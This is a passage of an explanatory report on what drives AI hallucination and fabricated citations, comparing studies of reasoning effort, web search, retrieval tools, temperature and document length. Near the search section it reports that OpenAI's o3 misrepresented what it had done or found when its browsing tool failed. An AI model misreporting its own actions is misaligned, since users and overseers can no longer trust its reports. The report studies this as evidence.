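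*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, September 2025) tested 12 models and found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy and often increased hallucination. The GPT-5.5 result suggests that longer reasoning now helps, at least for references.

Most of these findings fit the interpretation that reasoning helps when the model has stored the relevant facts but needs help recalling them. On this interpretation, reasoning adds little when the facts are already provided, and it can do harm when a request has no true answer and the model isn't free to say so.

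### Why the model matters so much

Reasoning cannot retrieve a title that the model never stored. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked each of 26 models to supply it without web search (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent were fabricated. The rate ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral.

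| Model | Fabricated, of all responses | Declined | Fabricated, of those answered | Author list right, of verifiable references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% | 61.8% |
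| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 98.4% | 0.0% | 98.4% | No verifiable references |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first only if its refusals count in its favour. It declined 52.1 per cent of requests, and 21.3 per cent of the references it did give were fabricated, a higher rate than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

Sonnet 4.5 named a verifiable paper about as often as Opus 4.6 (in 76.6 per cent of responses, against 77.6), but it got the authors right in fewer than three in ten of those references. Across all the models, only 51.7 per cent of the author lists that the team could evaluate were right. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically real and the co-authors were invented, so checking only the first name will miss the error. The best model got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors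 all right in 54.6 per cent of its responses.

These rates come from a hard test. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had been fabricated in a published paper, so there was no original to recover. Adjusting for this mix barely changed the results. The prompts also required complete details, including an identifier, which may have encouraged invention. Where users could not change the temperature, the models ran at their vendors' defaults, which differ, so the comparison describes the models as sold and not under equal conditions. Topaz and colleagues did not compare effort levels either.

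Fabrication rates are unsafe to compare across studies because the tests differ in difficulty. Naser reports that Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 18 per cent of GPT-4's references in short literature reviews were fabricated. GPT-5.2, released more than two years later, fabricated 36.4 per cent when it had to supply one particular reference. This does not show that GPT-5.2 is worse than GPT-4, because its task was harder: a model writing a review can choose familiar papers.

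In the biomedical test, for every developer with models of several sizes in the sample, the smallest model produced the lowest share of verifiable references. The share was 13.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash against 34.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 8.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini against 47.1 per cent for GPT-4o. Reasoning did not solve the problem for small models, as gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, fabricated 89.2 per cent of its references.

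A popular benchmark seems to contradict this. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 per cent. At launch, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that the main score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. It also reports that Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rises with model size but the hallucination rate does not.

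In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers very few questions correctly can therefore get an excellent rate by declining to answer the rest, so buyers need to look at accuracy as well. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with no reasoning that hardly anyone would choose for a literature review. By November the lowest rate was 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent.

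The same caution applies to vendors' figures. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for the model, then changed it to 2 per cent within about three hours. It also changed the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) documented the changes from archived copies of the page. Artificial Analysis (2026), using its own questions and denominator, measured 51 per cent for Astra and 92 per cent for Sol. Astra did better than Sol in both sets of figures, but neither set can be used to predict how many of Astra's references will be false.

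### What speaks for each choice

Higher effort costs time first and money second. Artificial Analysis timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at each of its five levels, of which medium is the default, and scored it on a broad set of difficult tasks:

| Effort | Wait before the answer starts | Average time per test task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 43 |
| Medium | 6 seconds | 6.6 minutes | 52 |
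| High | 37 seconds | 8.0 minutes | 55 |
| Extra high | 97 seconds | 9.4 minutes | 55 |
| Max | 200 seconds | 19.2 minutes | 57 |

In September, the average test task cost $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max, according to Artificial Analysis. A request for references is usually much shorter than these tasks, so it should cost less.

High effort is easy to justify for reference work. If Astra gains about as much from it as GPT-5.5 did, about half a minute of waiting will leave roughly one fewer unresolved reference in a list of 20. Searching four databases for a paper that may not exist takes longer than that. The case for going above high is weak. On the knowledge benchmark in September, Astra scored 44 at high and 43 at extra high, and Artificial Analysis had earlier found a difference of only one point in GPT-5.5's accuracy between the same two levels. Low effort, or none, is reasonable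 for shortening a paragraph or changing its tone, because the model does not have to supply any facts.

The selected effort level doesn't always fix how much a model reasons. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* explains that Claude Opus 4.8 reasons on some requests and not on others, and that its five effort levels only guide this. An answer recorded as "high" effort may therefore have had little reasoning behind it.

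Whether to prefer a model that often abstains depends on how thoroughly the output will be checked. At the rates in the biomedical test, 100 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 would produce about 35 verifiable references, 10 fabricated ones and 52 refusals. Opus 4.6 would produce about 78 verifiable references and 18 or 19 fabricated ones from the same requests. A team that looks up every reference gets more than twice as many usable papers from Opus 4.6. A team that checks only a sample, or checks in a hurry, may prefer the refusals from Opus 4.8, because a missing reference is easier to notice than a fabricated one.

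The hardest setup to defend is one in which a small or free model supplies references only because it is the default. On ChatGPT's free plan, for example, the default model is Luna, with reasoning off. Neither Topaz and colleagues nor Mobini and colleagues tested Luna, and newer small models may know more than the ones they tested. Still, the evidence from other model families is consistent enough that a firm should not let staff take citations from such a model until the firm has run its own test. An administrator can make a larger model with reasoning the workspace default for teams that cite sources. Someone with only a free account can press Think before asking for a reference, then look up any reference the model gives.

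## Web search and retrieval

Even a larger model that reasons for longer writes references from memory unless it is given the documents themselves. Web search can supply them, and so can retrieval from a firm's own files or a publisher's database. Search usually prevents most citations to sources that don't exist, but it is much less effective at stopping a model from citing a real source for a claim the source doesn't support.

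### What happens when search is on

Suppose the analyst asks ChatGPT how large the European heat-pump market was last year. With search on, the tool goes through roughly five steps, and fabricated content can enter the answer at any of them.

1. The model chooses whether to search. Its input includes a description of the search tool, and it generates either a search request or an answer. If it goes straight to an answer, everything in it comes from training, even though search was on.
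2. The model writes one or more queries. It predicts these like any other text, so they can contain a wrong assumption, such as the stale "2023" in the queries that rhyannonjoy recorded.
3. A search service returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and the software may fetch some of the pages. If a page is behind a paywall or the tool cannot open a PDF, the model may have two lines from a forty-page report.
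4. The model writes the answer with the extracts in its context, but nothing forces it to copy the figure from the extract instead of supplying one from memory.
5. The product attaches links. Some software takes them from the record of the search. In other products the model writes the address itself, and it can make up an address as easily as a title.

OpenAI tested what happens when the third step fails, by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its older reasoning model o3 misrepresented what it had done or found in 61 per cent of these tests. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, to admit such failures, and its rate was 11 per cent.

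At the fourth step, models sometimes mix memory with search results by design. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* advertises that the model balances online results with its own knowledge, for example to put recent news in context. This often improves the answer, but the reader can't see which sentences came from a web page.

A model can write a sentence from memory and then attach a link to a retrieved page that resembles it, so a link does not prove that the model used the page to write the sentence. Wallat and co-authors estimated in 2024 that up to 57 per cent of citations in retrieval systems are added this way.

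Retrieval from a document store differs mainly at the third step. Software cuts the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and gives the model the passages closest to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because the collection is closed, the software can block links to anything outside it.

### Results with search on and off

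In 2025, OpenAI ran the same factual questions with browsing on and off. The questions came from two public tests, FActScore (biographies of notable people) and LongFact (detailed answers about concepts or particular people, places and objects). OpenAI's o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

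| Model | Biographies, browsing off | Biographies, browsing on | Concepts, browsing off | Concepts, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Browsing cut errors in biographies by roughly three-quarters or more for every model here. Biographies contain many dates and job titles that a model may have seen only once, so search had many errors to correct. Browsing helped less on general concepts, where the models already made few errors, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it. The choice of model mattered as much as browsing did, since gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 did with it.

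*Nature*, in a report reposted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, gave OpenAI's LongFact figures for people and places, where GPT-5's error rate was 1.4 per cent without browsing and 0.8 per cent with it. These rates cover all wrong claims, including ordinary mistakes, and OpenAI, which sells the models, measured them with one of the models in the comparison. The subjects are also well documented. References are harder, and *Nature* reported that GPT-5 without internet access got 39 per cent of citations wrong in a separate test.

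OpenAI also tested its models with browsing enabled on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 9.6 per cent for gpt-5-main, the faster version that answered most questions. At least one major error appeared in 4.8 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 11.6 per cent of gpt-5-main's. OpenAI gave no matching figures with browsing off, and the models did not necessarily search every time browsing was enabled.

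OpenAI's 2026 documents are less helpful on the effect of web search. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus* reports that, on high-stakes questions, GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 26.8 per cent less than earlier models with the web and 19.7 per cent less without it. These reductions don't show whether the new model makes fewer errors with search than without. If the old error rate was 10 per cent in both settings, the new one would be 7.3 per cent with the web and 8.0 per cent without. If the old rates were 12 per cent with the web and 8 per cent without, the new ones would be 8.8 and 6.4 per cent, and search would be increasing errors.

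OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes no factuality test in its baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives factual error rates roughly 60 per cent lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen to be difficult, but does not give separate results with browsing on and off. Someone deciding in late 2026 whether to require search therefore has to rely on the 2025 figures, outside studies or their own test.

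### Why search may make no difference

In the diabetes reviews that Campbell and colleagues audited, web search did not reduce fabrication when reasoning was off. They give neither the counts for each search setting nor an explanation. Several explanations are possible, and someone with access to a model's API could test each of them:

- The model could have searched but didn't. The API's record shows whether it made any search requests. If fabrication falls when the developer forces a search, this is probably the reason.
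- The model searched, then wrote the reference list from memory. In that case, the fabricated references will be missing from the search results, while real papers in those results go uncited.
- The extracts contained prevalence figures but not full bibliographic details, and the model filled in the rest. Giving it complete records for the same papers should then remove most of the errors.
- Search did help, but the sample was too small to show it. If half of the 54 references came from each setting, the 95 per cent margin on the difference would be about 26 points. Identical rates could therefore hide a substantial benefit.

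The model may not have used its search tool, or it may have searched but still written the list from memory. Both explanations seem plausible, because reasoning would help in either case. It may let the model work out that it needs a source, and go back to what it found before writing the list.

### Whether the source exists

Someone checking a citation needs to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim it is cited for, and whether it was the right source to use. Existence is the easiest to test automatically, and Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did so for web links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

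Rao and his co-authors used another team's collection of answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The answers came from eight models with search and two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The researchers used software to request every link and to look for saved copies of dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted a dead link as stale if it had a saved copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

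| System | Links | Dead | Stale | No sign of ever having existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Across the ten systems, 3 to 13 per cent of links had apparently never existed. The paper's headline total is 53,090 links, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, and its pooled percentages match the smaller total.

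Those pooled percentages are 10.7 for deep research agents and 4.8 for models with search. The higher figure is a warning about Gemini's agent as it was in 2025, rather than about agents in general, because Gemini's agent supplied 73 per cent of the agents' links and so dominates their average. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5 per cent, did better than the average for models with search.

The difference is even larger for a whole report. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained around 15 that led to no known page. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links, of which one or two led to no known page. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict links to pages the agent has visited, while Gemini's agent may combine the patterns of several addresses into a new one. They could not check this because they had no access to either system's internals.

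If a dead link is stale rather than invented, the reader may find the page in an archive or at a new address. None of the roughly 109 dead links from four OpenAI search models based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a saved copy. Genuine search results usually include some pages that have since disappeared, so these models were probably writing some addresses from memory. None of the four is a reasoning model, which is consistent with the idea that the model in the diabetes audit could have searched and still relied on its memory.

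The archive test wrongly counts a real page as invented if the page is gone and the Wayback Machine never saved it, which is more likely for obscure sites. It also misses invented addresses that lead to live pages, and it doesn't check whether a working page is relevant. The researchers left out pages that refused automated visitors, many of them at academic publishers, because nearly all of those they checked with human-like browsing were live or blocked.

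Age is a bigger limitation. The ten systems include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and the other team released its benchmark in June 2025. All three vendors have since replaced these models, so the 3 and 13 per cent figures are not reliable estimates for tools on sale now. The study does show that a product can have search on and still return web addresses that don't lead to a page.

A second experiment used somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on questions that experts had written in 32 fields. About 8 per cent of 168,021 links were dead. For Claude, the rate ranged from 4.0 per cent in mathematics to 17.4 per cent in healthcare and medicine. The software took these links from the search records that the APIs returned, not from the text of the answers, so many of the dead links may reflect an out-of-date search index rather than invention by the model.

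A long list of links is not evidence that the links are reliable. GPT-5.1 produced 46 links per question, of which 8.5 per cent were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11, of which 4.2 per cent were dead.

### Whether it says what is claimed

A citation can link to a real source and still misdescribe it. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with every bibliographic detail correct. The model claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the test's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

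To catch such cases, their software opened the cited source, reading the full text where it could, and judged separately whether the reference was real and whether it supported the claim. On ten hand-checked answers to research questions, it agreed with two human readers on 97 per cent of the first kind of judgement and 88 per cent of the second. For the research questions, they published both failure rates with and without search:

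| Model | Reference failed, search off | Reference failed, search on | Content unsupported, search off | Content unsupported, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models. It removed 65 per cent of the unsupported claims for Claude but only 30 per cent for GPT-5.2, which left half of GPT-5.2's claims without support in the source it cited. Fan's team attributes the remaining unsupported claims to PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search results, so they often wrote about papers they had not read. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages, which probably explains much of the gap between the models.

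The benefit of search also varied by field. These are the shares of claims that failed on either count, except in programming, where they are the shares of whole answers containing an invented package or function:

| Field | GPT-5.2, search off | GPT-5.2, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
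| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

Search did not improve GPT-5.2's results on legal questions or Claude's in programming. The small rises could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 already did better without search in law than in research or medicine, so it had less room to improve there, but that can't be the whole reason, since a third of its legal claims still failed.

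These rates come from a deliberately hard test. The questions concerned niche material, the model had to cite a source for each factual claim, and each conversation ran for three turns. Later turns were often worse because the model could repeat mistakes from earlier in the conversation. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. When an analyst finds a false source, starting a new conversation is therefore safer than asking the model to continue.

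Search makes a larger difference when the question has one short, widely published answer. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web, and Fan and colleagues report 95.1 per cent with it. Search works well for looking up the year a company was founded, but poorly for summarising a paper that the tool has seen only as an extract.

### Professional tools with their own collections

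Legal publishers sell tools that retrieve cases and statutes from their own databases, which should prevent citations to sources that don't exist. The best-known test of these tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by Magesh and colleagues, who put just over 200 legal questions to three products in 2024 and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They preregistered the design and counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or the facts, or cited a source that did not support it.

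Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4. Retrieval from a curated collection reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. Many of the legal tools' hallucinations involved real authorities. Westlaw's tool, for instance, attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that does not appear in them.

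Here too, the hallucination rate depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate across all questions, but it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60 per cent of them. Its hallucination rate among complete answers was therefore above 40 per cent. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool 42 per cent.

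Magesh and his co-authors tested the tools' output, whereas Schwarcz and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), tested the work people produce with such tools. In their randomised trial, law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves from a legal database, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced some more. Both tools made the students more productive on most tasks. Where the gain from Vincent was statistically clear, it ranged from roughly 38 to 115 per cent.

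The two studies are compatible, because a tool can hallucinate on a sixth of difficult questions while its users submit work free of hallucinations, if they read the cases it links to. But the trial compared whole products with different models and interfaces, so it can't show how much of Vincent's advantage came from retrieval. Students who know that researchers will grade their work may also check more than a busy associate does.

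In 2026, Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from Magesh's study. With web search, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had failure rates of about a third. These rates are not directly comparable with Westlaw's 33 per cent, because Fan's team counted individual claims over three turns, while Magesh's team counted whole answers. Fan's team also tested general models, not legal products. The professional tools have changed since 2024, so a firm buying one now needs a current test on its own kind of question.

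Similar products in health economics come with bolder claims. *Reducing Hallucinations in HEOR Applications Through Retrieval Optimization and Context Engineering Techniques* (2026), a conference abstract, concludes that adding retrieval from source publications "eliminated hallucinations", but the experts who reviewed its reports found one or two relevant references missing.

*An End-to-End LLM Pipeline for Health Economic Technical Reports* (2026) claims "hallucination-free citations" in its title. It reports that every citation file imported into reference software without error, but a file with the wrong year can still import, and the bibliographic details were only 85 to 90 per cent accurate when first generated. The evaluation also covered only six reports, too few to show that the pipeline never hallucinates citations.

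### Whether it was the right source

A source can exist, support the sentence and still be the wrong one to use. In one of Magesh's examples, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and did set that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Someone who checked only that the case existed and supported the wording would have missed the error.

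Search can make this failure more common because it gives the model material for an answer. *WebGPT* (2021), an early OpenAI experiment, compared a model that could browse the web with GPT-3, which could not. When its prompt encouraged caution, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49 per cent of one set of questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, but it sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

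Models have improved a great deal since then, but what they retrieve still depends on what the search service offers. In the second experiment by Rao and colleagues, the instructions asked for academic or scholarly sources, but 18 per cent of the links in GPT-5.1's search records led to the discussion site Reddit. Some of those pages may be accurate, but few clients would accept a market forecast based on one.

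A curated database excludes discussion sites, but choosing a source from it still requires judgement. It may contain both an overruled case and the case that replaced it, or lack the most relevant paper. Software can't easily make this choice, because the right source depends on the document's purpose.

The analyst might get her heat-pump figure from a manufacturer's press release that quotes a research firm's estimate. The release is real, but she needs the firm's own report, which explains whether "market" means units sold or revenue and which countries count as Europe.

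## Temperature and the length of supplied documents

Once the analyst has the right reports, the temperature and the length of the documents also affect what the model does with them. Long documents are a bigger risk than a high temperature. The evidence for setting the temperature to 0, a common recommendation for factual work, is mixed, and the effects are mostly small.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

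Before the software picks a token, the model calculates a score for every candidate. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(yᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(yⱼ ÷ T)

Here yᵢ is the score of candidate token i, T is the temperature, and the sum (Σ) runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. The probabilities at another temperature are the unadjusted ones, each raised to the power 1/T and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 increase the most probable token's lead, and temperatures above 1 reduce it. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token.

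Suppose a model is writing the year in a reference. It gives an invented year a probability of 45 per cent, the right year 40 per cent and another wrong year 15 per cent. At temperature 0 it writes the invented year every time, and at temperature 1 it is wrong 60 per cent of the time. If the right year instead has a probability of 45 per cent and the invented year 40 per cent, the model is always right at temperature 0 and wrong 55 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

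| Temperature | Wrong answers if the invented year is most probable | Wrong answers if the right year is most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 47% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 63% | 60% |

A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only when the model's most probable answer is correct. The user cannot tell from a single answer whether that is the case.

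Consistency can also hide an error. If the analyst asks for the year three times at temperature 0, she gets the same invented year each time, which looks like confirmation. At temperature 1, all three answers would be that year only about 9 per cent of the time, so she would usually see that something was wrong. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem when ChatGPT writes code. Low temperatures could make it fail the same task every time, even when the task looked simple. Higher temperatures produced plausible code for some tasks it otherwise never solved, but lowered its success rate on easier tasks.

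### Temperature when the model has documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested temperature on a very large scale. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so software could check every answer against the database. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required combining facts from several. A third group was unanswerable because the questions asked about an entity that appeared in none of the documents or a detail that a particular document left out. Roig's fabrication rate is the error rate on this third group.

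The test covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. All 35 models answered questions about documents totaling 32,000 tokens. Of these models, 26 were also tested with 128,000 tokens and 11 with 200,000. Some models ran on more than one type of hardware, which gave 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

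Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of the 90 combinations, or 60 per cent. However, one of the higher temperatures produced the least fabrication in 48, or 53 per cent. Roig concludes that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

The count does not support that conclusion, because it compares one setting with three. If temperature made no difference, temperature 0 would have had the lowest fabrication rate in 22 or 23 combinations by chance. It had the lowest in 42, while the three higher settings averaged 16 each. The differences between temperatures were also small. At 32,000 tokens, a model's best and worst temperatures differed by a median of about 2 percentage points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

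A clear disadvantage of temperature 0 with long documents is endless repetition. Once repeating a phrase becomes the most probable continuation, software that always takes the most probable token cannot break out of the loop. Roig counted the answers that reached the maximum output length. For GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 2.59 per cent did so at 200,000 tokens and temperature 0, compared with 0.05 per cent at temperature 1. That 48-fold difference is the largest in the study. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the rate fell from 14.05 to 2.05 per cent at 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens most models had almost no such failures. Such repetition is a nuisance, but the reader will notice it, unlike an invented figure.

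Temperature 0 also did not guarantee the same result every time. One of Alibaba's Qwen models had a fabrication rate of 24.0 per cent on one server and 21.6 per cent on another of the same type. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 6.35 per cent on one hardware platform and 14.38 per cent on another, a difference Roig suspects was due to different versions of the software running the model.

Roig tested no commercial models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, and used documents built from templates, which are more uniform than real company reports. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and another firm, Signal65, donated the computing time. Generative AI drafted most of the paper's text before people revised it. Roig has promised to release the raw outputs, which would let others check the counts.

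### Other evidence on temperature

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice problems with five prompting techniques and found no statistically significant difference in performance between temperatures of 0 and 1. This is only weak evidence about fabrication, because a model choosing from a list of answers cannot invent one. *HalluDial* (2024) found that hallucination in conversations stayed fairly low and stable at lower temperatures, then rose sharply as temperature increased further.

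Small models are more sensitive to temperature than large ones. Li and colleagues tested 12 open models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. The largest relative change in the quality of a model's summaries was 154 per cent among small models and 4 per cent among large ones. The models are old now, but the result is a reason for caution when running a small model on an office laptop.

Software packages provide a cleaner test of invention. A package is ready-made code that a program downloads by name, and each name can be checked automatically in a public registry. An invented name is also a security risk, because an attacker can register it and attach malicious code. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight small open models asked to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming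 languages. On average, the models invented 29.7 per cent of the names at temperature 1 and 25.6 per cent at temperature 0.

Although the average change was modest, some rates changed sharply in both directions. Across the 32 combinations of model and language, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate in 16, raised it in 7 and left it unchanged in 9. For Rust packages, one Qwen model's rate fell from 63.1 to 31.7 per cent, while a small DeepSeek model's rose from 49.1 to 70.7 per cent. Eight of the nine unchanged rates come from two models whose figures match to the decimal at both temperatures in every language. Random sampling would be unlikely to produce such exact matches, so they may be a reporting error.

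*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that varying temperature between 0 and 2 had no significant effect on how often models hallucinated Rust package names (p = 0.49). The paper contrasts this with earlier work on Python and JavaScript, where higher temperatures often increased invention. The comparison included only four models, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. About 45 per cent of the names counted as hallucinated were real parts of Rust's standard library that the models had referred to incorrectly, and temperature may affect that mistake differently from outright invention.

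In newer models, any adjustment has less room to reduce fabrication. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the Python and JavaScript packages they mentioned.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many users cannot change the temperature. Typing "use temperature 0" into ChatGPT does not change it, because the software applies the setting separately from the text of the request.

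Vendors are also removing the temperature setting from their APIs. A programmer using Claude Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service reported the error "temperature is deprecated for this model" in the forum post *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. According to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many vendors' models, a request to Claude Fable 5.1 fails if it sets any temperature other than the default. Anthropic also rejects requests to switch off that model's reasoning. OpenAI does not accept a temperature for GPT-6 Astra while reasoning is on, and Astra's lowest effort level is "low", with no "none" option, so developers apparently cannot set its temperature at all.

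According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a temperature sent to Claude 5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, has no effect. With no error to alert the developer, a firm's template may still contain "temperature 0" from an older model, and the firm's logs would then record a value the model never used.

### How length affects fabrication

At about 500 words a page, Roig's three document lengths are roughly 50, 200 and 300 pages. If the analyst's two annual reports are 150 pages each, together they match the longest length.

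The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across all the temperatures and hardware tested. Someone who has not tuned the settings should expect a somewhat higher rate.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
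| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

The lowest rate of any model was 1.19 per cent at 32,000 tokens, and no model had a rate under 10 per cent at 200,000. Comparing those two figures exaggerates the effect of length, because Roig's 200,000-token test excluded models that did not natively support that length, including five of the seven that had rates under 10 per cent at 32,000.

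The comparison is fairer when limited to the 11 models tested at all three lengths. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, with a median increase of about 10 percentage points. Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate rose by only about 3 points, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7 per cent to about 70 per cent.

A firm cannot safely assume that a model tested on shorter files will do as well on longer ones. GLM 4.7's fabrication rate fell as files grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (about 200 pages), then more than quadrupled at 200,000 tokens (about 300 pages).

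Tests also need questions whose answers are not in the documents. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90 per cent of single-document questions correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5 per cent of the unanswerable questions and GLM to 3.4 per cent. A buyer who tested only answerable questions would have rated the two models about equal.

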